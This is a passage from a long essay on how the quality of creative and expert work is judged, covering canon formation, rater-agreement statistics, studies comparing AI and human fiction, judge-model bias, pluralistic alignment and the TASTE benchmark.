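Only one generator, ArtArk, had a higher average than the winners, by 1.4 points out of 100 on posters and 0.4 on the other works. All six did worse than the winners on originality. The scores for posters show how much depends on the weights:

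| Quality | Weight | Award winners, out of 10 | ArtArk, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of the theme | 20% | 8.04 | 8.27 |
| Originality | 30% | 7.72 | 7.14 |
| Visual organisation | 15% | 7.01 | 8.29 |
| Aesthetic expression | 20% | 8.23 | 8.32 |
| Finish | 15% | 8.04 | 8.40 |
| Overall, out of 100 | | 78.3 | 79.6 |

The winning posters would score higher than ArtArk if originality counted for more than about 43% of the total. They would also score higher if visual organisation were left out, because ArtArk's advantage on that criterion adds 1.9 points to its overall score, which is more than its lead.

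Organisation is also the quality on which the judge model's ratings look most doubtful, because it scored all six generators above the award-winning posters. One winner, a poster for a mass swim in Vienna's Danube Canal, scored 67 overall, while ArtArk's version scored 82.5. The juries may have overlooked poor layouts, or the model may have marked down a deliberately unruly design as badly organised, despite instructions to allow for experiment.

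The test could also favour the generators in other ways. They produced single still images made for the test, whereas the first picture on an award page may show only a detail of a book or a frame from a film. Chen and colleagues also host their code under the name ArtArk-AI, which matches the name of the top-scoring generator, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat the test.

A useful test would be to have the same judge model score the entries that the juries rejected. If it scored the winners no higher than the rejected entries, its preference for ArtArk would be weak evidence that ArtArk can match good designers. If it agreed with the juries about human work, its scores for generated work would deserve more trust, though designers would still need to check that it was not just giving high scores for a polish that generated images tend to have.

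## Creative writing: canons, expert readers and machine judges

The DesignTaste benchmark compared generated posters with prize-winning ones. Literary critics have long judged new writing similarly, by comparing it with the works in a canon. In 1880, Matthew Arnold advised critics to keep in mind a few lines by great masters such as Homer and Dante, and to use them as a touchstone for other poetry.

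Someone editing the ferry story might think of Katherine Mansfield's "The Voyage" (1921), in which a girl crosses overnight to the New Zealand town of Picton with her grandmother. It begins, "The Picton boat was due to leave at half-past eleven." Readers only gradually gather that the girl is leaving home because her mother has died. This gives the editor an example of how much an opening can hold back, which would be hard to state as a rule. But she can't tell from the example alone which of its features matter, and a writer could copy the departure time and the harbour but leave out the grief.

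T. S. Eliot observed in 1919 that when a new work joins the canon, readers see the older works differently. Critics who add a book therefore also change the standard for other books, so one can ask whether they had reasons for the change (P2) and whether it was an improvement (P3).

### How Zora Neale Hurston entered the canon

Hurston published *Their Eyes Were Watching God* in 1937. It follows Janie Crawford, a Black woman in Florida, through three marriages, and much of the dialogue is in Black Southern speech. Richard Wright, who soon became the best-known Black novelist in America, wrote in a review that it had no theme, message or thought, and accused Hurston of entertaining white readers the way minstrel shows had. The novel was out of print for most of the next forty years, and Hurston died poor in 1960.

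Her case was extreme but not unusual. The critic Paul Lauter pointed out in 1983 that a student in the 1950s could study American literature and read no Black writers and hardly any women besides Emily Dickinson. Earlier anthologies had included more of both. Lauter attributed the change partly to university professors, nearly all of them white men, becoming the main judges of American writing.

Nina Baym argued in 1981 that another cause lay in the critics' theories, which had come to define the truly American novel as the story of a man who escapes from society, with women representing the society he escapes. A novel about a household could hardly meet this definition, however good it was. Baym had written in 1978 that she had read a great many novels by nineteenth-century American women and found none that compared with *The Scarlet Letter*. But she also suspected that critics' supposedly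 literary criteria favoured a whaling ship over a sewing circle as a symbol of human community.

Hurston's defenders criticised Wright's standard in much the same way. The poet June Jordan argued in 1974 that Black literature needed both novels of protest and novels that affirm Black life, and that nobody had to choose between Hurston and Wright. Alice Walker, who had put a headstone on Hurston's unmarked grave, praised her for portraying Black people as complete and undiminished. Scholars petitioned to bring the novel back into print, and the University of Illinois Press reissued it in 1978.

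Critics also disagreed about how well the novel works. In 1979 Robert Stepto objected that Hurston tells most of Janie's story in the third person, which suggests that Janie never really finds a voice of her own. In 1988 Henry Louis Gates argued instead that the narrator's language gradually takes on Janie's idiom, until it is often hard to tell the two apart. Readers can check this claim against the text, whatever they think of Gates's politics.

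Syllabuses changed as well. The *Heath Anthology of American Literature*, with Lauter as general editor, came out in 1990 and included more than a hundred women. Hurston's novel became a standard text in American schools and universities. But teachers mostly added writers without removing many. When the Modern Language Association surveyed literature teachers in 1990, most still centred their courses on traditional authors such as Hawthorne and Melville.

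### Arguments or institutions

On one reading, Hurston's defenders won an argument. Wright's demand for protest conflicted with many readers' judgement that the novel was excellent, and Jordan gave a reason, which also applied to other books, for dropping that demand. This is a revision in the sense of (P2).

On the other reading, the institutions changed first. American universities opened their first Black studies and women's studies programmes around 1970 and hundreds more over the next decade. Their teachers needed books to assign, and publishers supplied them. If universities had kept hiring the sort of people they hired in 1950, Jordan might have convinced few of the people who wrote the syllabuses.

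Barbara Herrnstein Smith provided a theory for this reading in *Contingencies of Value* (1988). She argued that a work has value only for particular people with particular needs. Once a work has survived for a while, people teach, quote and imitate it, so it helps form the tastes by which later readers judge it. If she is right, Hurston's reputation will now sustain itself as Homer's does, however it began. The exposure effect that Cutting found with Impressionist paintings suggests one way this could happen.

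Smith denied that every judgement is therefore as good as any other. A judgement can be better for a particular reader, for instance because the critic knows what that reader needs. A developer who accepts this could still grade fiction for a known audience, but could not say that the audience's taste had improved.

John Guillory was sceptical of both sides in *Cultural Capital* (1993). He argued that a canon is an imaginary list that nobody has read in full, and that only the syllabus actually exists. Schools use the syllabus to teach a prestigious way of reading and speaking, and they teach it to some students much more than others. Adding women to the list, he argued, represents them symbolically but gives nobody more access to education. He also thought that biased judges explain less of women's absence than people suppose, since for centuries few women learned to write in the genres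 that schools preserve. This explanation fits the Middle Ages better than it fits Hurston, who published four novels and was then largely forgotten.

The institutions explain well why Hurston's defenders got a hearing, but not why those defenders chose her. From the 1970s publishers reissued hundreds of forgotten books by women, and most never became standard texts. If teachers had only wanted more women on the list, almost any of these books would have done. A sceptic can answer that Hurston's novel is short and easy to discuss in class, or that Walker's fame helped. Better evidence would be critics applying their new standard even when it went against them. Baym's verdict is a small example, because she had every reason to announce a masterpiece among the novels she had read, but did not.

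Guillory wanted to reform the conditions in which people judge literature, above all by widening access to education. He did not want them to stop judging it. A defender of (P3) can agree, and add that critics who have read Hurston are better placed to say what a good novel can be than critics who could not buy her books.

### Measuring agreement

If experts can't agree at all, there is no shared standard to grade by. Researchers therefore usually begin by measuring how much experts agree, and they have to allow for agreement that occurs by chance.

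Suppose two readers each pass or fail 100 stories and give the same verdict on 80. Each of them passes 70 stories. If they decided at random but kept to that rate, both would pass a story with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both would fail it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They would agree 58% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement they achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved:

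κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The correction for chance can be large. If each reader had passed 90 stories, chance agreement would be 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and the same 80 shared verdicts would give a kappa of −0.11. Fleiss's kappa makes the same correction for three or more readers.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the first example, that is 1 − 0.20/0.42, or about 0.52 again. Alpha can be used when some ratings are missing, and it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Researchers often call values between 0.41 and 0.60 moderate, but Krippendorff advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from an alpha below 0.667.

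Ratings of creative writing can fall on either side of that line. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects figures showing that ordinary readers rating how funny 10,000 texts were reached an alpha of only 0.12, while seven joke writers rating 80 texts reached 0.40. By contrast, the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.72 for readers using a scale of psychological depth in stories.

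### The Torrance Test of Creative Writing

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, measured how well experts agree about whole short stories. They adapted the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which psychologists have used since the 1960s. Eight writers, teachers and students of fiction proposed 126 measures of creative writing, which the researchers reduced to fourteen yes-or-no tests.

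They then took twelve stories from *The New Yorker*, summarised each plot in a sentence, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 write stories of similar length from the summaries. Ten other experts, including creative writing professors and literary agents, judged the 48 stories without knowing where they came from. Three experts read each story. The table shows how often the stories passed, with Fleiss's kappa for the experts' agreement:

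| What the test asks | New Yorker | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the parts form a satisfying whole? | 92% | 33% | 56% | 0.27 |
| Is the pacing appropriate? | 94% | 53% | 61% | 0.39 |
| Is there a good balance of scene and summary? | 92% | 50% | 58% | 0.27 |
| Is the use of metaphor, idiom or allusion sophisticated? | 89% | 36% | 14% | 0.37 |
| Does the ending feel earned? | 92% | 19% | 33% | 0.48 |
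| Does it balance inner life and outward action? | 92% | 19% | 36% | 0.32 |
| Are different perspectives convincing, even unlikeable ones? | 72% | 17% | 19% | 0.44 |
| Are the turns both surprising and appropriate? | 89% | 19% | 31% | 0.39 |
| Is the form original? | 64% | 8% | 0% | 0.41 |
| Is it free of clichés? | 92% | 44% | 19% | 0.40 |
| Will a reader get an original idea from it? | 75% | 19% | 11% | 0.66 |
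| Is its world believable to the senses? | 94% | 42% | 58% | 0.33 |
| Are the characters developed enough? | 61% | 17% | 17% | 0.31 |
| Does it have a subtext? | 89% | 11% | 6% | 0.66 |
| Average | 85% | 28% | 30% | 0.41 |

GPT-3.5 passed 9% of the tests. No test had a perfect pass rate even for the published stories, so a grader who required a story to pass all fourteen would reject some good fiction.

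Perhaps surprisingly, the experts agreed more about whether a story was original or had a subtext than about whether it held together. This is probably because nearly all the published stories had a subtext and almost none of the AI stories did, which made most verdicts easy, whereas many AI stories were borderline on coherence. Kappa depends on the stories as well as the readers, so these experts might agree much less about twelve stories that had all appeared in *The New Yorker*.

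Experts agreed more closely on the total number of tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69 between their totals. Some of this agreement comes from errors cancelling out, as they do when a competition averages wine scores, but the large gap between the professional and AI stories also raises the correlation.

The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage. They had to work from a one-sentence plot, and when a story was too short, the researchers had the model expand it, up to 20 times if necessary, which may have produced padding. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) points out that the human stories also come from a narrow, high-end kind of fiction.

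Current models write far better than Claude 1.3, but it is hard to say how they would do on these tests because later studies, such as *CreativityPrism* (2025), have often replaced the experts with judge models. In the original study, all three models' verdicts had almost no correlation with the experts'. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) gave the judge model a reference story to compare with, much as Arnold would have advised, and the model's verdicts matched people's on up to 75% of pairs.

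More recent judge models can still be poor at using the tests. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (Liu, Bahja and Lee, 2026) had three models score long stories from 1 to 10 on each of the fourteen questions. One, a Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters, gave a 10 in 93% of cases and was dropped. The other two agreed only weakly about which stories were better, with a score of 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A high mark on the Torrance test therefore means little without knowing which judge gave it.

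### Trained readers and general readers

Later experiments with human readers show how much the result depends on who is reading and how the model was trained. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Nearly all the writers had a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in writing or were studying for one. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with twenty excerpts by the author, a description of the style and an outline of the passage.

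The same 28 writers, along with 516 college-educated general readers, then compared human and AI passages blind. No writer judged their own passages. In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

A follow-up by Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, used 131 general readers and went by the majority verdict on each pair. These are the results for quality of writing:

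| AI passages by | Readers | Pairs in which most readers preferred the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| Three models with instructions only | Trained writers | 17% |
| Three models with instructions only | General readers | 56% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | Trained writers | 62% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | General readers | 69% |

The two papers appear to share their data on the trained writers, so they are not two independent findings about experts.

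Without fine-tuning, the models produced prose that general readers slightly preferred and trained writers mostly rejected. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of these passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the first round, the trained writers tended to dislike whatever the detector flagged. The density of clichés explained about a sixth of this effect, so the writers were reacting at least partly to identifiable faults in the prose.

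The trained writers did not know which passages came from their colleagues, and they preferred the machine's passages once the clichés had gone. This counts against the suspicion, which Bourdieu's work encourages, that expert taste is only a way for experts to recognise their own kind. But their preference was modest. In the 2025 paper's estimates, a trained writer would choose the fine-tuned passage 58% of the time and a general reader 70%.

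Trained writers also agreed with one another far more than general readers did. Their kappa for quality was 0.41 in the first round and 0.67 in the second, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for general readers. General readers as a group clearly leaned towards the AI passages, so they weren't choosing at random, but they often disagreed with one another on individual pairs.

The reasons they gave differed too. General readers praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One found the sentences unbearably long in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, although long sentences were a famous feature of his style. Trained writers gave longer explanations and more often quoted particular lines, discussing the narrator's perspective or what an image contributed. Such reasons are easier for others to check, but they don't show that a general reader is wrong about what he enjoys.

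The experts' standard has itself changed over time. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who observed that American writing programmes taught "show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s and then moved to something close to the opposite, "find your voice". Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) note in *LitBench* that these programmes also assign very similar books, which they take as a sign that people's preferences converge. Guillory would say that schools make them converge, and on that view some of the experts' higher kappa comes from a shared syllabus.

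These findings all concern short imitations. The fine-tuned model had trained on an author's complete works, while the human writers competing with it had twenty excerpts, and nobody had to invent a plot. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) found that long fiction remained difficult for AI. It also found that the same model produced markedly different novels depending on how people accessed and prompted it, so "AI writing" is too broad a category for a single verdict.

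### Learning who wrote it

Some weeks after the experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon told the trained writers which passages had come from AI and interviewed 21 of them. One said she had been looking mainly for readability and might have chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. Others shifted from judging the prose to valuing the process and intention behind it.

In the first response, the writer has a reason to revise her standard. She noticed that the criterion she had used conflicted with the one she believed in, and she can apply the correction to human writing too. The second response is harder to assess. If a writer never cared how a text was written until a machine outperformed her colleagues, she may be changing the definition of good writing to exclude machines. But people value an original painting above a perfect forgery, and a reader may want to know that a real person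 once felt what a poem describes. The test is whether she would also mark down a human novel that its author wrote quickly and for money.

Suspicion of AI use alone can change how people read the same text. In May 2026, judges of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize praised a regional winner for its "voice of restraint and quiet authority". Other readers soon claimed that the story had telltale signs of AI, and a detection program flagged it as AI-generated, according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*. The author denied using AI. The foundation behind the prize said it was satisfied that he had not, and the story went on to win the overall award, as Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reports.

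### Teaching a model what readers like

A developer who wants a machine to judge stories first has to choose whose judgement it should match. Fein and colleagues chose the users of a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and vote for the ones they like. They collected 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing, and treated the story with more votes in each pair as the better one.

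Raw vote counts favour older stories, which have had more time to collect votes, so the researchers used only pairs in which the winner was the more recent story. Longer stories also tended to win, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer favoured either side.

They used the pairs to train reward models, which give each story a number, r, for how much people will like it. In the standard version, the probability that readers prefer story A to story B is

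1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two stories with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen by a reader. If one scores one point higher, its chance is 73%, and if two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the readers' actual choices as probable as possible.

The best reward models picked the more popular story in 78% of the test pairs. The best model without reward-model training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 73%, and some small open models did little better than chance. Training a reward model to write out its reasoning before choosing reduced its accuracy to 72%.

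These figures show that a forum's taste is partly predictable, but it may not be the taste a developer wants. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winning stories often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour. "The Voyage" might not do well there. Votes also make a story more visible, which brings it more votes. Smith makes the same point about the canon, but on a forum this happens within hours.

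The researchers also tested their reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 British and American crowd workers compared the story the reward model ranked highest with the one it ranked lowest. They chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41%. That margin is small for the two ends of a ranking of 64 stories, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices matched the readers' no better than chance.

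### A judge that prefers AI stories

In August 2026, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared a judge model with human readers on 200 very short stories. Half came from the same Reddit forum. The rest came from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. The readers were 115 volunteers, from professors to people with no university education, and 91% were native speakers of Italian. The judge was Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024. Neither the readers nor the judge had any information about who wrote a story, and both gave marks out of 5 for eleven qualities. Five of them were:

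| Quality | Readers on human stories | Readers on AI stories | Judge on human stories | Judge on AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

Readers found the two groups about equally creative. The difference was larger than chance would easily explain only for authenticity and elaboration, where readers rated the AI stories higher. The judge scored the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities. It gave every AI story full marks on six of them, including creativity and originality, so those scores could not separate the better AI stories from the worse ones.

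The judge's ranking of the human stories correlated weakly with the readers' ranking, with rank correlations of 0.23 for creativity, 0.31 for elaboration and 0.01 for surprise. Readers tended to call a story creative if they also found it novel, original and surprising. The judge's marks for creativity correlated most strongly with its marks for elaboration, which suggests that it gave detailed stories higher marks for creativity.

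Some of the mismatch may arise because each story had only about two ratings, and the average of two ratings is a rough guide to what readers in general think. Suppose two readers' marks for the same story correlate at 0.3. Their average then has a reliability of 2 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.3) = 0.46, and even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only √0.46, or about 0.68. But this noise can't explain why the judge preferred AI stories, because random errors would not consistently favour one group.

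Translation is a more serious complication, because readers could choose English or Italian and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian. Many readers may therefore have compared AI stories with human stories in an AI's wording, which would tend to hide differences in style. The human authors were also amateurs on a forum, so readers' equal ratings of the two groups don't conflict with the much larger gap between AI and *The New Yorker* in 2023.

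The judge, Llama, seems to have preferred something that AI stories have in common. Tutone and colleagues call this bias self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories. They used only one judge, and a stronger model might do better.

Some evidence suggests that more than one model has this weakness. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, compared seven judge models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with five human raters on 200 short literary texts in Persian. On texts by human authors, the models' average correlation with the raters was 0.40 for originality and 0.35 for elaboration, but only 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness. Giving the models a reference text did not help, because their verdicts then depended heavily on which reference they saw. Many of the texts were only a sentence long, so the result may not apply to stories.

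*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* reports that model ratings follow people's closely when ranking story-writing systems, but only weakly or moderately when rating a single story. Averaging over many stories reduces random errors but not a shared bias towards AI prose, which would favour whichever system wrote in that style.

Using several judges has the same limitation. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), five models scored 950 creative responses, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.59 for quality and 0.65 for novelty, which compares well with many human panels. But four of the five models came from OpenAI, and they may agree because they share preferences that readers do not.

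Removing the author's name may not make a judge model blind either. *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026) found that leading models recognise AI prose about as well as specialised detectors. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models were asked to do this, so the result doesn't show that they do it while grading. A developer could look into this with passages like those of the fine-tuned GPT-4o, which detectors mostly took for human work and trained writers preferred. If a judge model gave high marks to ordinary AI prose but not to these passages, it would probably be rewarding AI style rather than good writing.

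## Turning expert judgement into written standards

A developer whose judge model rewards the style of AI prose might try giving it better instructions. Experts seem the right people to write them, but they disagree about which openings are good and which moral considerations matter most. The developer therefore needs to know whether anyone can write a standard clear enough to grade with while its users still disagree about it.

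### Why judges disagree

Suppose two editors mark the same opening of the ferry story. Their rubric tells them to reward openings that withhold something readers will want to know. One editor passes the opening and the other fails it, which could happen for three reasons:

- **Error.** The second editor skimmed the sentence in which the narrator hides a suitcase. She changes her verdict when she rereads it.
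- **An ambiguous criterion.** The narrator announces that she has a secret. The first editor counts this as withholding something, while the second counts only what the narrator leaves out without comment.
- **A reasonable difference in values.** Both editors agree that the opening keeps a secret and leaves readers slightly lost. One thinks the secret is worth the confusion, and the other doesn't.

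A second reading corrects the error, and averaging several judges reduces the effect of such errors. The ambiguity requires new wording. None of these remedies helps with the difference in values. The developer can record both verdicts, let users choose between them, or ask a larger group to decide, but asking a larger group only shows which view is more common.

The developer can go wrong by mistaking one kind of disagreement for another. If she treats a difference in values as an ambiguity, she may keep rewording the criterion until it favours one editor's view. The editors' scores will then match, but only because the rubric no longer requires their judgement. If she treats a misreading as a difference in values, she will preserve an opinion that the editor would have dropped after a second look. She can't identify the cause from the scores alone, because either kind of disagreement could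 produce a kappa of 0.4, so she has to ask the editors for their reasons.

### Pluralistic alignment

She could also stop looking for a single standard and build a model that represents the disagreement. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways to do this:

- **Overton pluralism.** The model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked about the house, the model would set out the case for selling and the case for keeping it.
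- **Steerable pluralism.** The model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as that of a Catholic or a utilitarian.
- **Distributional pluralism.** The model gives each answer as often as some population does. If 70% of Canadians would sell the house, a model that represents Canadians should recommend selling 70% of the time.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the last condition as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g). For a question x and a group g, the probability that the model gives answer y should roughly equal the probability that a person in the group gives it.

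Each form has its uses. A researcher testing a survey needs a model whose answers vary as people's do, and a novelist may want a model that can argue like her villain. Sorensen and colleagues also found evidence that the usual training methods reduce distributional pluralism, perhaps because those methods optimize for an average preference and treat variation between people as noise.

The main criticism of pluralistic alignment is that it represents views without assessing them. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to assistants that give one answer after another. If a user asks whether to fear death, such an assistant reports what Epicurus and Thomas Nagel thought, but the user still can't see why they disagree or whom to believe.

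This is slightly unfair to Overton pluralism, which admits only reasonable answers, so somebody has to assess them first. But Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or large parts of the population would agree with it. By the second test, a defence of the slave trade would probably have been reasonable in Britain in 1780. Sorensen and colleagues recognise that a badly drawn Overton window leads to false balance, and suggest that a model could state how much support each answer has. A developer may also exclude answers on other grounds, such as safety, but she would need a standard for that, and another to say which of the remaining answers has the better argument.

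Steerable pluralism leaves more room for grading. If a model answering as a utilitarian says that promises bind whatever the consequences, it has made a mistake that even people who reject utilitarianism can recognise. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns that a change of answer is not enough, because a model may respond to the label "utilitarian" without reasoning as a utilitarian would. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of decisions in organisations, found that models in one domain were about equally accurate even though they differed widely in how well their decision process matched the organisation's. Grading only the decisions would have missed that difference.

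Building such models has become easier. An earlier system combined a general model with several others that represented particular communities, then used another model to summarise the results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one small model to give several perspectives. The developer still has to decide which perspectives belong in the answer.

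### TASTE

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, took the opposite approach and looked for cases in which one answer is clearly better. They wanted to know whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. No answer key exists for this, because much of the research concerns risks from systems that nobody has built yet. They made one as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which questions might have prompted 93 proposals by human researchers. The team discarded the poor questions and added some of its own, which left 45, and the model wrote 135 new proposals in answer to them.
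2. Ten safety researchers, with between six months' and four years' experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four of them read each proposal.
3. The four split into two pairs. Each pair talked through its disagreements, and then everyone rescored.
4. The team kept two proposals for comparison if one researcher, after the discussion, was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. It also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 comparisons.

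The answer key is that one researcher's preference. To estimate how well other experts would do, the team used scores from researchers who had not discussed those proposals with her. Their scores matched her preference 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 comparisons for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

Baig and colleagues report that discussion and a filter for strong confidence together raised agreement from 53% to 68%, even before they required a two-point gap. Their detailed figures show how much of the increase came from discussion. The table gives agreement with researchers in the other discussion pair, so a researcher could not raise it just by persuading her partner. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement.

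| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All labels | 53% | 49% |

Agreement across all labels fell slightly after the discussions. It rose by nine points among confident labels, but with 76 comparisons before and 65 after, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The discussions may still have helped researchers recognise which of their judgements deserved confidence.

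The recorded discussions are more informative about why the researchers disagreed. A language model helped sort the transcripts, so the shares are approximate. The last column lists possible ways to settle each kind of dispute.

| Source of disagreement | Share | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Rereading |
| One did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Reading that work |
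| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer text |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered its question | 5% | A clearer text or rubric |
| They had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work | 23% | An experiment |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% | A decision about the weights |
| Other reasons | 19% | |

About a quarter of the disagreements came from errors of reading or knowledge, a tenth from ambiguities, and a fifth from differences in values. Another quarter don't fit neatly into any of these categories. For example, two researchers may disagree about whether a technique will work. One of them may well be wrong, but neither has been careless, and nobody can yet tell which one is wrong. A developer should not classify such a dispute as a difference in values just because it has lasted.

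On the finished benchmark, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the key 60% of the time. Nearly all the others did about as well as guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. The models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite the rubric's instructions. When the team hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 comparisons between proposals written for the same question. On the 74 comparisons between proposals for different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

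With 92 comparisons, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the test can't rank models with similar scores. The researchers also had an advantage over the models because they had discussed the proposals with a colleague.

### Standards that experts write and then freeze

TASTE's answer key gives preferences without the reasons for them, so a model has to work those out itself. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) tried to put such reasons in writing. Most of them work at Forum AI, a company that sells evaluations of AI systems. They argue that AI companies can't credibly grade their own products, but a similar doubt applies when a company that sells evaluations tests its own method.

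The team began by showing senior practitioners answers from AI models and asking what in those answers had led to their judgements. A small group turned the interviews into draft criteria, and other experts applied the drafts to real answers. When they disagreed about an individual item, a senior expert ruled on it. When they kept disagreeing about the same criterion, the team took this as a sign of unclear wording or a badly divided scale, and revised the criterion. When they seemed to differ at a deeper level, which the team calls "reasonable pluralism", a larger panel considered the case and took a majority vote if it still couldn't agree.

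The team then froze the criteria and adjusted only the judge model to match the experts' labels as closely as possible. Freezing the criteria first prevents a developer from quietly redefining "neutral" as whatever the judge model can easily detect.

The first trial used answers about political news. Two experts who had not written the criteria applied them separately. The table shows how much the experts agreed (Krippendorff's alpha) and how well the judge model matched the final expert labels (F1). F1 combines the share of the judge's labels that are correct with the share of cases deserving a label that the judge finds. A perfect F1 score is 1.

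| What the criterion asks | Agreement between experts | Judge model's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| What type of source is this? | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Does a state control the outlet? | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Is the answer roughly neutral? | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| If not, which way does it lean? | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The team had set 0.67 as its minimum for agreement, and the question about political lean fell just short. Agreement on neutrality seems high for such a contested idea. In an earlier study by other researchers, people judging balance and freedom from bias reached a kappa of only 0.21. The two studies used different texts and measures, but the written procedure probably helped. It first sorts requests by type, so that an answer arguing for a policy, for example, counts as neutral if the user asked for that argument.

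Goldfarb and colleagues also had two AI coding agents devise their own rubrics for sources without seeing any expert labels. The judge given the experts' criteria agreed closely with the experts on which sources were problematic, with a kappa of 0.79, while judges using the agents' rubrics reached only 0.03 and 0.30. The experts' criteria therefore contained information that the agents had not worked out for themselves. This result cannot show that the criteria are right, because the experts used the same criteria to label the sources. Even with those criteria, the judge's scores for the sourcing of whole answers correlated only weakly with the experts' scores, at 0.37.

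The criteria also reflect one side of some disputed questions. An answer about what somebody should do must be balanced and not steer the reader. That rule is sensible for political news, but it would pass the therapist Ye's essay complained of, who tells her client that she could leave or stay. An adviser who told the woman to sell the house and gave excellent reasons would fail. Goldfarb and colleagues do not claim that their definition of neutrality is the only one or the best, and they say that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere. Experts can therefore agree about whether an answer meets a written standard while disagreeing about the standard itself.

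### What models can put into words

A written criterion is useful only if its reader understands it as the writer did, and the reader is often a model. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* tests how well one model can convey a criterion to another. Take the question whether a joke ends with a surprise:

1. One model labels a set of jokes "yes" or "no".
2. A second model sees the jokes and the labels, but not the question, and writes down the rule that it thinks produced them.
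3. The first model applies this rule to new jokes. If the labels match those it gives under the original question, the criterion has come through.

The study covers 1,270 criteria from fields such as humour, fiction, peer review and patents. It uses 14 open models of different sizes and extrapolates from them to larger ones. The models could already convey 321 of these criteria. For another 884, performance was still rising with the models' ability. For the remaining 65, it levelled off below the level they reached on simple rules, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

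Criteria about a small part of a text, such as how a joke's set-up leads to its punchline, were often among the easy ones. Criteria such as whether a story's world is coherent were more typical of the rising group. The 65 criteria that levelled off tended to depend on a text's author and audience, as with a comic's voice or a community's in-jokes. Adding examples barely helped with these, and GPT-5.6, a much stronger model, also failed to convey any of them well enough to meet the standard.

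The researchers found human studies for 37 of these 65 criteria, and people agreed moderately or well on 76% of those 37. In one study, trained viewers identified parody in television scenes with an alpha of 0.82. By contrast, people agreed poorly on 53% of the 679 other criteria with human studies, which models could convey or were improving at.

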